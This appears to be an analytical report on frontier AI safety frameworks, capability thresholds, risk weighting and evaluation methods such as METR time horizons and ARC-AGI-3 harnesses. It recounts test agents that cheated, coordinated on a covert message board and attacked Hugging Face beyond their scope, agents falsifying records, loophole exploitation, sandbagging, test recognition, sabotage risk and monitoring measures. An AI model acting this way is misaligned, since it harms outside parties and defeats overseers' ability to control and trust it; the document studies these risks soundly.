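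I think the objection is right about the tests and the consequences but less so about the thresholds. Anthropic revised its AI-research threshold in April and July 2026 and its novel-weapons threshold in May, and the current texts define the baselines and the people involved in some detail. Over roughly the same period, it loosened its promises about what would follow if a threshold were crossed. Defining a threshold is a separate choice from promising a response or picking a test. A developer can admit that it doesn't know which test will be best next year and still state exactly which actor, target and baseline the test must represent.

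Even a small edit to the actors a policy considers can change what a developer must defend against. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its third-level security had to withstand. It reasoned, coherently, that the main weapons danger at that level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests) than through theft.

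Anthropic has added some outside checks. At least one external reviewer must examine a risk report if it covers a model past the AI-research threshold and the public version omits important information. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. Another outside party checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

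Other developers also rely heavily on their own judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the 2025 version "isn't much of a commitment", because it specifies little about the tests or how sure OpenAI must be of the result. Readers have to look for the tests in the reports that accompany each model. The critique also notes that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out its response to critical capabilities. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that framework's governance section thin and the company's accountability to outsiders limited.

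Stelling and colleagues measured these gaps more broadly and gave twelve frameworks a median score of 18%. Their criteria cover how developers identify, analyse and treat risks and how they govern that process, so vague thresholds are only one reason for the low scores. A developer could also earn credit for a measurable threshold even if it assumed the wrong attacker. The score is therefore better evidence of how completely a developer has described its risk management than of whether its thresholds are set correctly.

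In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute graded developers on what they do as well as what they publish. Anthropic received the highest overall grade and led five of six domains, partly because of its relatively well-established framework. OpenAI led the sixth, risk assessment, because it ran a broader set of evaluations and worked with a wider range of outside testers. xAI, which had used numerical criteria in 2025, fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade.

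## Which environments matter for catastrophic risk

A developer that writes "hardened targets" or "basic technical backgrounds" into a threshold gives weight to some environments and excludes others. For catastrophic risk, an environment's weight should be proportional to the harm a system could do by succeeding there. Estimating that harm takes some arithmetic, but mostly judgement about who will use the system and where.

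### Weighting environments by harm

A pathway to harm is a particular route by which the use of an AI system could end in damage, such as a criminal group breaking into a hospital's network and demanding a ransom. The expected harm from one pathway in a year is

number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success

A developer can estimate the risk from each pathway it knows about by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm a success would cause, and can then add up the results. The number of attempts depends on how often people use or place the system in the environment, and for a rare event it can be well below one a year. A capability test measures only the chance of success. The weight this chance should receive is the number of attempts multiplied by the harm, which is called the environment's risk weighting.

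*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies the formula to cyberattacks and subtracts the harm that attackers would cause without AI. The table below shows the same calculation for two pathways, using invented figures.

| Pathway | Without AI | With AI | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud against small firms, $1 million per success | 1,000 attempts a year, 5% succeed: $50 million | 2,000 attempts a year, 10% succeed: $200 million | $150 million |
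| Catastrophic attack, $1 trillion per success | One attempt in ten years, 0.1% chance: $100 million | One attempt in ten years, 1% chance: $1 billion | $900 million |

With AI, fraud succeeds ten times as often as the catastrophic attack, but the catastrophic attack adds six times as much expected harm. The catastrophic attack is also harder to test. A system with a 1% chance of success has a 37% chance of failing all 100 independent trials, and testers might then conclude that it can't do the task at all.

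The weights are based on guesses. If someone attempts the catastrophic attack once a century instead of once a decade, the attack adds only $90 million a year, and fraud becomes the larger problem. But people can use evidence to debate that guess, such as how many groups have tried to build weapons capable of such an attack. No comparable evidence could settle the choice of reference machine in Legg and Hutter's formula.

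Other weightings suit other purposes. Weighting by economic value makes bookkeeping very important and pathogen design almost irrelevant. Weighting by human norms, as Hendrycks and colleagues did, gives science very little weight, and weighting by simplicity gives almost none to any real company's network. None of these schemes gives an environment more weight because success there would do more damage.

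*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate the harm from AI-assisted attacks. Analysts first estimate how often attackers who use little or no AI attempt an attack, how likely each step is to work, and how much damage a successful attack does. Experts then judge how evidence such as a model's benchmark score should change those estimates. A computer simulation draws many values from the experts' ranges to produce a range of possible total harm. Unlike a pass mark alone, this method connects a test score to expected harm, but the connection is only as reliable as the experts' judgement.

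The method has trouble with attacks that nobody attempts today. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) notes that such attacks have a baseline of no attackers and no attempts. Multiplying zero by any amount of uplift still gives zero, so analysts have to guess the new numbers from scratch. AI could also help attackers choose and plan their attacks, which might increase the number of attempts without improving any single step. The general equation in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* allows the damage per successful attack to change, but the paper's main cyber calculations keep it fixed. That assumption would fail if AI let attackers hit larger targets.

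### Five steps and one weak link

On most pathways to catastrophe, several steps must all succeed. Suppose a pathway has five independent steps and the attacker gets one try at each. A model with a 90% chance of success at every step has a 0.9⁵ chance of completing the pathway, or 59%. If its chance at one step falls to 10%, its average success rate across the steps is still 74%, but its chance of completing the pathway drops to 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 7%. If a person or a tool reliably completes the weak step, the chance rises to 0.9⁴, or 66%.

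The table also includes a more even model with the same 74% average. The last column shows the results if a helper always succeeds at the step that is hardest for the model.

| Model's chance at each step | Average score | Completes the pathway alone | Completes it with a helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% at all five | 90% | 59% | 66% |
| 90% at four, 10% at one | 74% | 7% | 66% |
| 74% at all five | 74% | 22% | 30% |

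Of the two models that average 74%, the even, more general one is three times as likely as the jagged one to finish alone, but less than half as likely to finish with a helper. Which model is more dangerous therefore depends on whether the threat model includes a person who can cover the jagged model's weakness.

A helper who is unlikely to succeed alone can still make a model much more dangerous. For example, a person who always manages the jagged model's weak step but has only a 30% chance at each of the other four would complete the pathway less than 1% of the time. The model alone would complete it about 7% of the time. If the person did the weak step and the model did the other four, they would succeed 66% of the time, so a test of the model alone would understate the danger by a factor of ten.

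Improving the weak step also affects the model's chance of finishing alone much more than it affects the average. Raising that step's success rate from 10% to 20% doubles the chance of finishing, while raising a strong step's rate from 90% to 100% increases it by only a ninth. Either change adds two percentage points to the average. Testers who know which step limits a pathway should focus most of their effort on it and ask who or what else could complete it.

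Real pathways are messier than this. An attacker who could retry the weak step freely would need 22 independent tries to have a 90% chance of getting through it. That might take an afternoon in software but years in a laboratory, and repeated failures on a defended network could alert the security team. The steps also may not be independent. A badly run network is probably weak at several points, so an attacker who gets past the first defence has a better than usual chance against the next. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* also acknowledges that it simplifies by counting each step as either a success or a failure. An intruder may get in so clumsily that later steps become harder.

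### Users, developers and institutions

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) explains a safety framework that describes each threat as a combination of deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published the framework with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Its "red lines" are unacceptable outcomes, and its "yellow lines" are concrete scenarios that could contribute to them. Under the framework, a developer can deploy a model in the green zone with routine monitoring, must add safeguards and control deployment in the yellow zone, and must suspend development or deployment in the red zone.

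In July 2025 the laboratory reported that none of the models it had tested was in the red zone. Models have since advanced, and in August 2026 the newsletter AI Safety in China reported that several had crossed a key threshold in Concordia AI's own monitoring. The laboratory also tested whether groups of agents would collude in fraud. Its decision not to assign that risk a zone, because a model's capability alone doesn't determine it, has held up better than its red-zone results.

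Developers mostly agree that malicious users with a laboratory or a network to attack matter. *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, found an emerging consensus that frameworks should cover weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. How much a misuse case matters depends largely on access to the model's capabilities. If safeguards stop 99 out of every 100 attempts, the expected harm falls a hundredfold even though the model can do just as much. The expected harm rises again if someone steals the model and removes the safeguards.

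Attackers also choose their targets. When one kind of organisation improves its defences, they can move to another, so a developer can't set the weight it gives each environment just once. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly warns that capability thresholds alone may miss how people use a system after its release.

A catastrophe that starts inside a developer's own systems may not need a human attacker. Anthropic's threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" applies when a system could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. The threshold depends on how much people rely on the system and what it can access, as well as on its ability. Risk weighting explains why it requires only moderate ability. A system that works in such a setting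 every day has many opportunities for sabotage, and the possible damage is so large that even a small chance of success matters.

Anthropic expects this threshold to apply first to systems that major AI companies use widely in their own work. Such a system could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Later, the threshold may also apply to systems in government. A system's access determines what it could damage, and people who rely on it heavily are less likely to notice the damage. For example, an assistant that can edit training code becomes more dangerous if the engineers stop reading its edits.

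A developer can therefore reduce this risk without making the model less capable. Anthropic's recommended measures include restricting what each system can access, reviewing its code and monitoring its behaviour, together with evidence that it lacks the ability or inclination to sabotage. The policy also requires Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of this kind than any it has publicly analysed. This is sensible because a duty tied to release would miss internal use, where the danger is likely to appear first. But the policy does not define "highly relied on" or "extensive access" in measurable terms, so Anthropic has to decide when a system meets those conditions.

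Institutions that depend on AI can suffer a catastrophe even if no person or AI intends one. The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, from Shanghai's AI45Lab, includes accidents in critical infrastructure, where a single failure can cascade, and "systemic" risks, which arise when widespread AI use doesn't fit existing social and economic institutions. The risk of accidents depends on the chance of an error. A system that makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets one in 10,000 badly wrong will make a serious mistake about every ten days.

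More capability can make these accidents less likely. *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* (Burden and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) points out that a very incompetent system is dangerous because it doesn't do its job. But an improvement can backfire if managers respond by removing the people who used to catch mistakes. A threshold that requires safeguards only as capability rises is poorly suited to this setting. Limiting where institutions may use a system and how much they may depend on it would address the danger more directly.

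### When the test became the dangerous setting

Developers run tests partly to find dangerous abilities before anyone can use them for harm. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests caused harm outside the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave hacking exercises to tens of thousands of AI agents, intending to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, discovered that they could communicate, and set up a message board.

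About 1,200 agents used the board over several days, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, even though they recognised that this was outside their assigned tasks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had reported that the agents aimed to steal solutions to the test, but METR later concluded that they mainly seemed to want to understand how the test scored them.

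OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests so that it could measure their full ability. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that the company didn't plan to release. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. A safety policy that considered only released models, with their normal refusals, would have ignored this environment.

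The exercises called for an isolated agent to attack a practice target. The agents' real environment also contained shared company infrastructure, hundreds of other agents and an outside company. OpenAI itself had placed the agents there, so the chance of use in that environment was 100%. But the attack fell far short of a catastrophe. It is strong evidence that developers should include their own tests among the environments they assess, though it reveals little about how much damage such an incident could do.

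METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. About 7% of the agent records they evaluated contained passages that the agents had falsified, all on a small scale. The agreed scope did not cover a later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, so concern about this setting doesn't depend on a single case.

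METR also found that the agents in this incident reached milestones they could not have reached alone, often because some of them risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. Suppose ten agents each have a 30% chance of completing each of five steps. If they work separately, each has a 0.2% chance of finishing, and the chance that at least one finishes is about 2%. If all ten attempt every step and one success lets the whole group move on, the group has an 87% chance of finishing.

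That calculation assumes independent attempts, and copies of the same model probably share many blind spots, so a real group would gain less. But even a much smaller gain could make a single agent's test result misleading. If a threshold mentions only "the model", testers have no reason to test several hundred copies working together.

### Does breadth deserve its own threshold?

A developer can weight only the pathways that someone has thought of. To hedge against the others, it could set a threshold for breadth and strengthen safeguards once a system performs well across a wide enough range of environments, even if nobody has found a specific dangerous ability.

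Existing frameworks leave gaps that such a threshold could cover. Stelling and colleagues gave one framework 0% for identifying unknown risks because it described no process for finding new ones before deployment. Their review also includes criteria for tracking a capability, including that the harm must be plausible, measurable, severe and new. A danger that nobody yet knows how to measure would fail those criteria, however serious it was.

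Breadth also helps a system or its user adapt to defences. For example, suppose a specialist has a 60% chance of success on one of ten pathways and no chance on the others, while a generalist has a 30% chance on each. The specialist looks twice as dangerous before defenders act. If they block its only pathway, its chance falls to zero, while the generalist can switch to one of the nine others and still have a 30% chance.

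*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* supports a version of this argument for loss of control. According to the document, systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence are the hardest to control. A future self-driving car might outperform every human driver and still pose a negligible risk of loss of control, because it could do little besides drive. The document therefore treats limits on generality as a safety tool. One of its examples is machine unlearning, which suppresses particular harmful abilities in a trained model. But a developer has to know which abilities to suppress, so unlearning still depends on a list of named harms.

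Critics of a breadth threshold can argue that it would distract developers from catastrophic harms. The Frontier Model Forum explains that frontier frameworks exist to give extra scrutiny to the most severe risks, while developers manage many others through ordinary procedures. Meta, for example, develops threat scenarios for each catastrophic outcome in its framework. Naming the harm helps a developer choose a response, such as filtering requests about pathogens, whereas a high breadth score doesn't show which safeguard to use. A threshold low enough to serve as a hedge would probably cover every leading model already, and it would still miss a system that was good only at designing pathogens.

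A more general system isn't always more dangerous. Burden and Hernández-Orallo treat capability, generality and control as separate quantities, and derive the first two from Hernández-Orallo's curve of success against difficulty. They acknowledge that a more general system takes longer to make safe because there are more tasks to check, but its behaviour is also more predictable at any given difficulty.

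Two systems can both have a capability of 5 even if one solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it, while the other solves half the tasks at every difficulty. The first is far more general, but only the second could complete a dangerous task of difficulty 8.

In this scheme, control is how reliably and deliberately an agent acts. Burden and Hernández-Orallo illustrate it with an agent that crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding pits. They calculate its risk as the chance of falling into a pit, averaged over a distribution of grids. The agent has more control if the squares it visits are more predictable. They argue that this lowers the risk, because an agent that rarely strays from a successful route has fewer chances to fall. As they concede, the argument works only if the agent's goal is safe, so the fact that the Hugging Face agents acted deliberately doesn't show that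 they were low-risk.

On balance, breadth is a better reason to look for new dangers than to impose a fixed set of safeguards. A developer whose model had become noticeably broader could ask experts to search for harmful uses without a prepared list, much as Stelling and colleagues recommend, and then set a threshold for anything serious they found. As with Magic's coding benchmark, a false alarm would do little harm. Automatic safeguards are easier to justify when a broad system also has extensive access and little supervision, because the developer may not have time to write a new threshold before the system finds a pathway to harm that nobody listed.

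## From test results to performance outside the test

To weight environments by harm, a developer also needs to know how likely its model is to succeed in each one. It usually can't measure this directly, because it shouldn't let a model attack a working hospital, for example, as a test. So it tests the model in a safer environment and infers from the score what the model could do elsewhere.

### From a score to a claim

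Suppose a model solves 30 of 40 hacking exercises, and its developer wants to know whether a criminal could use it to break into a hospital's network. The score helps only if the exercises resemble the hospital's network, the criminal's harness would be about as good as the testers', the testers got the model to perform as well as it can, and the scoring counted only real successes. Even then, the developer has to extrapolate from practice servers to a network that people are defending. An error at any of these steps can make the model look more or less dangerous than it is.

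| Step | Makes the model look too capable | Makes the model look less capable than it is |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of tasks | The tasks are tidier than real ones, or the model saw them in training | The tasks leave out what the model does best |
| Harness | The test supplies tools or hints that a real user would lack | A real user could build or buy a better harness |
| Elicitation | Testers make more effort than any likely attacker would | Testers give poor instructions or too small a budget, or the model holds back |
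| Scoring | The model cheats, or an automatic check accepts poor work | A broken task or strict check rejects good work |
| Extrapolation | Real settings include alert defenders or call for judgement | Attackers can retry, pick weak targets or get human help |

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, belongs in the first row. It raises the score without making the model better at new tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the organisation ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests, reports the best scores only on tasks that it keeps fully or partly private. In a dangerous-capability test, contamination is more likely to cause a false alarm than a missed danger. A harness that limits the model's performance is more worrying because it can make a dangerous model appear safe.

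### One model, two harnesses

ARC Prize's newest test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a model into unfamiliar games without telling it the rules or the goal. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, although it had already solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters.

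OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages instead of deleting them. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. Although OpenAI had an obvious interest in finding fault with the test, the two settings were ordinary features of its service for software developers, so an attacker with access could have used them too.

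ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The "provider adapter" uses memory features that the model's developer designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness allows like-for-like comparisons, while the adapter shows how well a model performs with those features.

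By late 2026 the difference was large for all the leading models. The table's figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, except for one Claude Fable 5.2 score, which comes from ARC Prize's results page. The page doesn't label the harness used for that score, but its scores for the other two models match their adapter results.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
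| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (harness not labelled) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard harness but apparently trails it by two with the adapter. A policy with a 75% threshold would cover only Fable based on the standard harness results, but all three models based on the adapter results.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* made a similar point about the 99.9% that the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored with the adapter in September, since the same model scored 62.7% on the standard harness. The headline goes too far, though, because the new model was also much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, whose best score on the standard harness was 7.8%. With similar memory settings, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 38.3%, though on a different set of games.

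The adapter run scored higher and cost less. At the highest reasoning setting, ARC Prize spent about $17,000 on it, compared with about $26,000 on GPT-6 Astra's standard run. The adapter score is more relevant to a threshold that concerns what a user could achieve, but it isn't an upper limit. In a third harness, GPT-6 Astra could run its own code, and it wrote small programs to solve individual games. A perfect score would still be weak evidence of how the model would perform in the hospital because, as ARC Prize acknowledges, the games have fixed mechanics and clear goals that the real world often lacks.

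### How METR calculates a time horizon

A percentage score on a set of games is hard to relate to anything outside them. METR's time horizon instead uses a unit people understand, the time a skilled human needs for a task. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. They have about five years' experience on average. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of two hours and eight hours give four hours. For some tasks without reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates.

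The AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results. If a task takes a human time t and the model's horizon is h, one can write the curve as

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula comes from item response theory, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. A model with a four-hour horizon and an invented β of 0.6 should succeed on 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 48 minutes.

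The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the model works, and models usually finish several times faster than a human would. A model's odds of success also vary between tasks at its horizon length, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5, released in 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker whose task fell in the first third could have relied on the model to succeed.

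METR chooses the harness on a small separate set of tasks, and both software and human reviewers check the main runs for cheating. Errors in the human timings are harder to fix. The people METR hires know little about the project behind each task, so METR thinks its times probably overstate how long an expert would need, which would make models' horizons too long. Leaving out failed human attempts makes horizons too short. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting those failures raised horizons by 28–47%. It also found that a systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A reported horizon of ten hours could then be anywhere from about four to 23 hours.

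The doubling time, by contrast, changed by less than 10% in every variation. Errors in the timings therefore affect a policy threshold set at a fixed number of hours more than they affect a forecast based on the trend.

Equal multiples of human time may not be equal increases in difficulty for a model either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI barely increased between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Moving from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

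### What the November 2026 figures describe

By May 2026, METR was warning that its existing tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November it published results from longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

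A doubling every 3.6 months is roughly a tenfold increase each year. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2019 at 196 days, which is less than a fourfold increase each year. A 27-hour horizon would grow to about 270 hours after a year at the faster rate and about 98 hours at the slower one. A developer that used the horizon to decide when to prepare safeguards would have to choose between these trends without being able to determine from the tests which will continue.

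The 27-hour figure also applies only to tasks whose answers can be checked. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested. Their results were weaker where success depended on judgement, although they were improving there too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

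One likely reason is that developers can train models by trial and error much more easily when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics and warned that it might not extend to work that is harder to verify.

METR's main figure is based mostly on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. These tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and are scored automatically. In July 2025, METR compared other domains and found that horizons grew exponentially there too, but differed greatly in length between domains. The models it tested are now outdated, but the comparison is still relevant to interpreting the main figure. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. A model with a 27-hour horizon on software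 could therefore have a horizon a hundred times shorter, about 16 minutes, on another kind of work. For this reason, the software figure should not be used to describe a model's abilities in laboratory biology.

Even within software, models do worse in ordinary jobs than their results on tidy tasks suggest. METR found that performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converted scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index into METR-style time horizons at an 80% success rate, then compared them with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The conversion may account for some of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain ratios that large by itself.

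For a safety threshold, though, how much to discount a time horizon depends on the threat model, and ordinary office work may be the wrong comparison. Someone breaking into a computer system can often tell when an attempt has succeeded and can discard the failures, so some attacks may resemble METR's tidy tasks more than a day's work at OpenAI does. A fraud that depends on winning someone's trust over several weeks is probably closer to the messy tasks.

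### Tests that models outgrow or recognise

A test is saturated when the best models score close to the maximum, so it can show little or no further improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A successor that was far better at hacking could score no higher on ExploitBench, so the test would not show the improvement when the developer most needs to know how far the model's abilities exceed what it can measure.

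Scores can mislead even before they reach the maximum. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores can usually rank models but can't measure how much better one is than another. Ten extra points might mean a trivial improvement or the difference between failing and succeeding at something important.

Harder tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two people time every task would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, which could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks. The tasks also wouldn't stay hard for long. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would rise from 27 hours to 32 in under a month.

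Models can also distort their own results. Sandbagging lowers a model's score, while exploiting loopholes in a test raises it by giving the model credit for work it didn't do. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to exploit such loopholes.

Testers can look for both problems in a model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning before the model's release. METR found many cases of cheating but concluded that GPT-5 probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results could be misleading, so the assessment was not fully independent.

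This method works only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured how much models can do without writing any reasoning. Across 43 benchmarks, GPT-5.5 had a 50% time horizon of about three minutes, meaning that it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people that long. The horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019. A model with a three-minute horizon would probably struggle to work out an elaborate plan without writing, but deciding to get a question wrong may take much less reasoning.

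Whether a model recognises a test matters even more when testers are measuring propensity. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted scope. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked something outside its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a big improvement if Astra would behave the same way in real use. The result is much weaker evidence if Astra recognised the test, which may have been fairly easy because the scenario was modelled on a famous incident.

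### Ruling an ability in and ruling it out

Someone who swims across the English Channel can clearly swim long distances. Someone who can't swim one length of a heated pool, even after good lessons and an honest effort, can't swim the Channel. We can conclude much less from success in the pool or failure in the Channel, because someone who can swim a length may be unable to cross the Channel, and someone who fails to cross it may still be able to swim across a lake.

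If a model passes a capability test that is at least as hard as the real task and closely resembles it, the model has the ability, provided that it didn't cheat and hadn't seen the answers. One clear success can be enough to show this. It doesn't matter much whether the testers could have tried harder, because better elicitation would only have raised the score.

A failure supports the opposite conclusion only under stricter conditions. The tasks have to be easier than the real one or cover a step that the real one requires. The testers have to try at least as hard as a determined user would, with an equally good harness and enough attempts to make failure through bad luck unlikely. The model also has to perform as well as it can. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 didn't meet the harness condition, because two available settings tripled its score on the public games. If ARC-AGI-3 had been a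 test for a dangerous ability, a developer that relied on the low score would have underestimated the risk from users who knew of those settings.

Even a well-run failure rules out only what the test covered, so a model that failed alone might still succeed with a human helper.

A single test can rarely both rule out a dangerous ability and prove that a model has it. Easy tests are the most useful for ruling an ability out, until models start passing them. The developer then needs a harder and more realistic test, which it may not be able to run. Until it does, it can't conclude that the model is safe or that it is dangerous.

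Developers in this position often say they "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after testing couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The phrase describes the evidence, so the model could be well past the threshold or still some way short of it.

The phrase can also cover two different situations. In one, a model has passed every easier test its developer could devise, which is a reason for concern. In the other, the tests were so few, or the elicitation so weak, that no score could have ruled anything out, and the developer has learned almost nothing about the model. A developer that uses the phrase should therefore publish which tests the model passed, how hard the testers tried, and what result would have ruled the ability out.

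## Cyberattack thresholds and the targets they name

Cybersecurity testers can get closer to the real task than testers in most fields, because they can let a model attack a private copy of a browser or operating system that millions of people use. In September 2026 OpenAI relied partly on such tests in deciding that a model had crossed its highest cyber threshold. That threshold concerns attacks on "hardened" systems, which have extra protections that make flaws harder to find and limit what an intruder can do with them.

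### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI has two cyber levels: High, for models that remove bottlenecks limiting the scale of cyberattacks, and Critical, for models that could make a new kind of severe attack possible. A model can qualify for each level in either of two ways. One of them involves zero-day exploits, which are working attacks on flaws the software's maintainers don't yet know about.

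| What the model can do | Tools | Targets | Number of targets | Human guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High: automate whole operations | Not stated | "Reasonably hardened" | Not stated | Little or none, since the work is automated |
| High: automate finding and exploiting flaws | Not stated | Anything with "operationally relevant" flaws | Not stated | Little or none, since the work is automated |
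| Critical: develop zero-day exploits of all severity levels | "Tool-augmented" | "Hardened real-world critical systems" | "Many" | None |
| Critical: devise and carry out novel attacks from start to finish | Not stated | "Hardened" | Not stated | Only a general goal |

OpenAI doesn't define the difference between "reasonably hardened" and "hardened", and "many" could mean five systems or five hundred. The definitions also leave out the time and money available, the success rate, and whether anyone is defending the target. A browser can be hardened without anyone monitoring it, but a company's network is usually much harder to attack when a security team is on duty.

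Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, put one of its cyber levels much lower, at fully automated opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security. A model could reach that level and still fail against every hardened target. By 2025 the company was using a level based on consequences, which a model reached if it gave enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. This wording names no targets, so assessors have to choose them. But it adjusts to changes in defences, because a model adds less expected harm when its likely targets are better protected.

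Anthropic's main table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks. In 2024 Anthropic listed cyber operations as an ability it was still investigating, and planned to ask experts how models might both increase and reduce the threat. The row is probably missing mainly because a model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the people who maintain the software. Anthropic's misalignment threshold could cover a system that hacks its own developer, but no row covers a criminal who uses a model to attack a power grid.

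### How OpenAI designated Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached this conclusion after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

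OpenAI acted before it was sure, tightening the isolation of its test environments, strengthening the protection of Astra's weights, monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and pausing internal activities that didn't yet meet the new security requirements. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), automated systems alert staff to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models.

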